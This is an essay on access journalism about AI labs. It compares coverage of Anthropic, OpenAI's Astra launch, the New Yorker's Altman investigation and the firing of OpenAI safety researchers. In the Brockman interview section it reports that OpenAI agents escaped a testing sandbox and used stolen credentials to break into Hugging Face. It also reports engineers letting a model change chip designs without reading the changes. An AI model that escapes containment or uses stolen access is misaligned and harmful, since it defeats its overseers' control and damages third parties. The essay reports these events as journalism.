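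AI reporters may also differ from the journalists in Li's sample, who on average wrote fewer than two articles a year about each company they covered. A full-time AI reporter writes about the same few labs repeatedly, and so has more in common with the reporters Li classed as less independent. If those reporters' weaker results came from closeness to management, the problem could be worse in AI journalism. But reporters also learn from repeated coverage how a lab works and which of its employees to trust, and this knowledge may matter more for a technical subject than for quarterly earnings.

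These studies are also old. The data in the 2012 study end in 2007 and Li's end in 2012, before executives made much use of podcasts to reach the public. Even the 2018 survey predates ChatGPT. Dowling (2026), OpenAI's first communications hire, argued in *Axios Communicators* for engaging with the press at a time when "going direct is often the default". A lab that can reach its audience directly gives up less by refusing an interview, so its threat to refuse is more credible. But a reporter who never expected an interview has little to lose by criticising the lab.

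Labs still have reasons to talk to independent reporters. Another issue of the Axios newsletter describes mainstream interviews as riskier for companies than friendly podcasts, because the company cannot control the story. It also describes them as more rewarding, because press coverage can make a company look legitimate to investors and potential employees.

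## How reporters with and without access have covered labs' safety claims

Hao believes technology companies still trade access for friendly coverage on a large scale. When Cadwalladr asked her how common access journalism was, she answered "Hugely" but gave no figures. She blamed the weak finances of the news business. Many publications rely on scoops to bring in readers and subscribers, and she thinks the companies exploit that weakness. The 2018 survey of financial journalists supports her claim about the incentive, but not about how many reporters give in to it.

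Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than four decades and writes for Wired, had defended access a year earlier in an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. He said that if a company lets him in, he gives it a fair hearing and lets it tell its story, but he also talks to people outside the company, including its critics. He thinks the article should describe the company's people and how they work in enough detail that critics can later cite what the company told him, rather than be "a giant editorial attacking the sector".

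Hao and Levy are partly talking about different kinds of work. She has in mind outlets that need a steady supply of scoops, while he writes long features that take much more reporting. A reporter with no interviews can still be fair to a company by sending it the "no surprises" email that Hao recommends. Their real disagreement is over whether a reporter who has been given access can still test the company's claims.

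Published work is a better guide to how reporters cover labs' safety claims than either journalist's description of the trade. Four prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, chosen because the reporters' access differed, can be compared on which safety claim the lab made, whether the reporter checked it against outside evidence, and what access added. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often access softens coverage.

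### Levy's profile of Anthropic

For his 2025 profile of Anthropic, Levy sat in on meetings and interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. Amodei's central safety claim is that a careful company should build the most powerful AI itself, because its example will push competitors to raise their standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies on dangerous AI in the months after Anthropic published its own in September 2023, but they might have done so anyway. A reporter can't find out from inside Anthropic's offices whether it influenced them, because the people who could say work for its rivals.

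Levy's access mainly showed him how Anthropic operates. He hadn't expected Claude, the company's AI system, to become a theme of the article, but it kept coming up in the meetings he attended, and the company treated it somewhat like another employee. Critics could use this detail, as Levy hopes they will, to ask how much a company that warns about AI already relies on it, but the detail is not evidence that Claude is safe.

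Levy's best example of pressing a company comes from a story about Microsoft. He was writing mostly about its success, but he also asked for interviews about conduct that regulators were investigating. The European Union was looking into Microsoft's treatment of Slack, a competitor, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining other conduct. The regulators had already identified what Microsoft might have done wrong, so Levy could ask precise questions. A reporter writing about Anthropic's safety work in early 2025 had no comparable investigation to draw on.

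Levy thinks his reputation for fair stories helps him get access, which is an example of the selection effect. But after he published a book about Facebook in 2020, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again. He said in 2025 that he had not interviewed Mark Zuckerberg since. If a fair book can end a reporter's access, going easy on a company may do less to preserve that access than reporters hope.

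### Brockman's interview about Astra

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shortly before the company announced its Astra model in 2026. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after the announcement, Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet". An aligned model does what people intend. Thompson next asked about the matter-of-fact tone of OpenAI's announcement. He did not ask how OpenAI had measured alignment or whether anyone outside the company had checked the claim.

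The timing may explain part of this. Thompson said he hadn't seen everything OpenAI was publishing about the model. An interview before a launch lets the company make its claims before outsiders can test them. Thompson could have reduced the problem by adding a note once he had read OpenAI's test results, or by arranging a second conversation for the following week.

Thompson was much tougher about security. In July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Thompson told Brockman that OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity. Brockman replied that the agents had been working in a sandbox, an isolated space for running software safely,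 and Thompson objected that the company clearly hadn't tested it enough. When Brockman mentioned a cybersecurity programme that OpenAI had announced in February, Thompson asked why the company had not used its models to test its own sandbox. Brockman conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time" to act, though he thought the weaker models of that period would have achieved much less.

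Brockman told Thompson that early in the year OpenAI had begun planning for models skilled at hacking and had assigned some of its best engineers to build a far more secure sandbox, which they did. He didn't say when they finished it or whether the agents that escaped had been running in it, and Thompson missed the chance to ask.

Thompson may have pressed harder on the break-in than on alignment because the break-in was public and OpenAI had admitted it, so he could reject a vague answer, while on alignment he had little besides Brockman's word. This is more likely than that he was protecting his access, since he would then probably have gone easy on the break-in, which was the more embarrassing subject.

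Brockman also gave the kind of detail Levy values in the interview, recalling that OpenAI had used one of its models to improve a computer chip's design. About a month before a deadline, the engineers decided to let the model keep finding improvements instead of spending the time reading what it had changed. He stressed that they had designed the chip so they could verify the results. Even so, people who doubt that humans will closely monitor advanced AI can now cite this example from OpenAI's president.

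### The New Yorker's investigation of Altman

Thompson also asked Brockman about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Brockman attributed the firing to "interpersonal tensions", and they moved on after one follow-up question. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent about a year and a half reporting on the same events and their causes. The New Yorker published their article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, in April 2026. It is about 16,000 words long, according to the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

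Farrow and Marantz had a good deal of access. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said they had talked to Altman more than a dozen times, and to more than a hundred people close to him. They also had internal documents, including, according to Tech Brew, secret memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. They wrote that the documents amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in a passage quoted by Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

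The article examines OpenAI's founding promise about safety. Farrow said Altman had won over Musk and leading researchers by telling them the lab would put safety first and be willing to slow down. According to Tech Brew's summary, the article argues that OpenAI systematically abandoned this mission as it grew. The article cites allegations that Altman deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. Critics inside the company also described a plan to have countries, including China and Russia, bid against one another for AGI. OpenAI answered that this was one of many ideas it had considered, and it never carried the plan out.

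Marantz told WNYC Studios that they had found no smoking gun, only many small episodes that added up. The quality of the documents therefore matters. Sutskever and Amodei now run competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote these documents while they still worked there, so commercial rivalry is a weaker objection to the documents than it would be to a recent interview. Sutskever, however, was trying to persuade the board to remove Altman and had little reason to record anything in Altman's favour.

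Altman's cooperation helped the reporters test what he said. After he returned to OpenAI in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his firing, as the departing board members had demanded. The firm's earlier investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with The Verge's podcast Decoder, Farrow said that this time the firm gave its findings only orally, and the public got a press release of about 800 words. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge said this was a lie. Farrow thinks the statement was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. The directors who joined later could settle the matter by saying whether they received the briefing.

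Access also affected what the reporters left out. Farrow said he spent many hours on the phone with Altman near the end and dropped some material when Altman persuaded him that it could be sensationalist, even if it was true. Readers can't tell without seeing the cut material whether this was what a critic of access journalism might call softening or a careful reporter's decision to omit accurate but misleading details. Farrow had a strong reason for caution, since he had spent months looking into lurid rumours about Altman's private life that rivals were spreading, and had found nothing to corroborate them.

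David Remnick, the magazine's editor, had interviewed Altman in 2023 and compared the experience to "interviewing a cloud". He too had access to Altman, but could not get firm answers in a single conversation. Farrow and Marantz could go back to Altman repeatedly and check what he told them against memos and other witnesses' accounts. Altman conceded to them that a tendency to please people and avoid conflict had caused problems, particularly early in his career, and said he had at least partly moved past it.

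### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI did not invite coverage of the dispute over its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, posted a letter they had written to the company's safety oversight groups. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 9 October sets out both sides.

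OpenAI had promised to allow outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. The researchers urged it to keep these promises, and said they feared that its communication about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

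OpenAI said an investigation had found that the employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say which information it meant.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. As with the three years of silence in Hao's case, it is hard to tell whether the company's grievance is about confidentiality or criticism. A reporter would need to see the policy and the messages to METR, and to learn how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees whose work was less awkward for it. An interview with an executive would add little without those records. METR could also help, since it knows what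 Korbak told it.

The firings may also affect future reporting, though neither side said the three had leaked anything to journalists. If staff conclude that talking to an approved evaluator can get them fired, they will probably be more nervous about talking to a newspaper.

### Labs' changing need for reporters

In 1984 Levy phoned Microsoft to say he was coming, and soon met Bill Gates in his office with no press officer present. Executives then badly wanted magazine covers. Levy told CJR that Zuckerberg no longer needs them because he can reach the public through podcasters who won't press him, including one who asked where he went to college. In 2025 Levy thought the AI labs were still keen to talk. He said they were "involved in something pretty scary" and that it was in their interest to give a journalist some access.

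In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, while Farrow and Marantz were still checking facts for their article. Farrow said the purchase gave a company under scrutiny more direct control over the conversation. The timing may be a coincidence, since acquisitions usually take more than a few days to arrange. TBPN's hosts can still ask OpenAI hard questions, but they now work for the company.

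Dowling, OpenAI's first communications hire, published his defence of engaging with the press the following month. His career was in press relations, so his view is perhaps unsurprising, but Levy gives a reason to think he is right. Levy believes the unwelcome passages in his Microsoft story gave the whole article credibility. A company can't get that credibility from a show it owns, because the audience knows the company pays the hosts.

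Other reporters manage with little official help. In June 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review devoted an issue to access, and Amos Barshad and Carolina Abbott Galvão interviewed four journalists who each cover a single company. According to an extract in *When a biz reporter covers just one company* (Roush, 2026), these reporters rarely get to speak to the leaders of the company they cover and spend years collecting secrets from the outside. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for The New York Times, once counted its press officers. "There's one of me; there's an army of them," he said. Although Barnes has covered one company closely, his position is very different from that of the reporters in Li's study who relied mostly on management.

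CJR's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026), from the same issue, collected the views of investigative reporters. Michael Rezendes was on the Boston Globe team that exposed sexual abuse in the Catholic Church in 2002. The cardinal of Boston refused to meet the team or even look at faxed questions, so they relied on victims, lawyers and court records. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica said that his reputation with whistleblowers makes senior officials less willing to talk to him, but that people often respond once a reporter shows them facts they can't deny.

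Jason Leopold of Bloomberg, who gets many of his documents from the US government under the Freedom of Information Act, said, "For me, access means access to documents." This approach is harder to use on an AI lab because the law doesn't apply to private companies, so reporters can use it to get only what a lab has told a federal agency. For the rest, they depend on leaks, lawsuits such as Musk's, and outside evaluators such as METR, whose report on the Hugging Face break-in came out in late August 2026.

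### Money from labs and from people worried about AI

Money could also bias coverage in either direction. OpenAI pays publishers to license their articles and has given grants for journalism, including $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Its licensing partners have included The Atlantic, Vox Media, the Associated Press and the owners of The Wall Street Journal, Wired and The New Yorker. The Atlantic and Vox Media attach notes to articles about OpenAI saying that their journalists work independently of the deals. Some of what they have published supports this. The Atlantic ran an extract from Hao's book, and Vox Media's The Verge gave Farrow a long interview. The New Yorker also published its investigation after its owner had signed a deal. But readers can't see the stories that editors turned down. Some journalists have financial or professional ties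 that could bias them against AI companies. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of books, and he told CJR that he didn't vote on the matter because he writes about both companies. Farrow belongs to the group of authors in a copyright suit against Anthropic.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Some of its money comes from philanthropies that also fund work on catastrophic AI risk, and critics say the fellowships tilt coverage towards that subject. Tarbell and its partners reply that funders have no say over stories and that the host newsrooms keep editorial control. This is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate articles, but a weaker one to the charge that they influence which subjects get a reporter, because a newsroom with a free AI specialist will probably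 publish more about AI. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose reviewer faulted Hao for dismissing catastrophic risks, though the reviewer may well hold that view regardless of who pays. A researcher could test whether the fellowships change coverage by comparing how newsrooms' coverage of AI risk changed after a fellow arrived with how it changed at similar newsrooms that applied for a fellow and did not get one.
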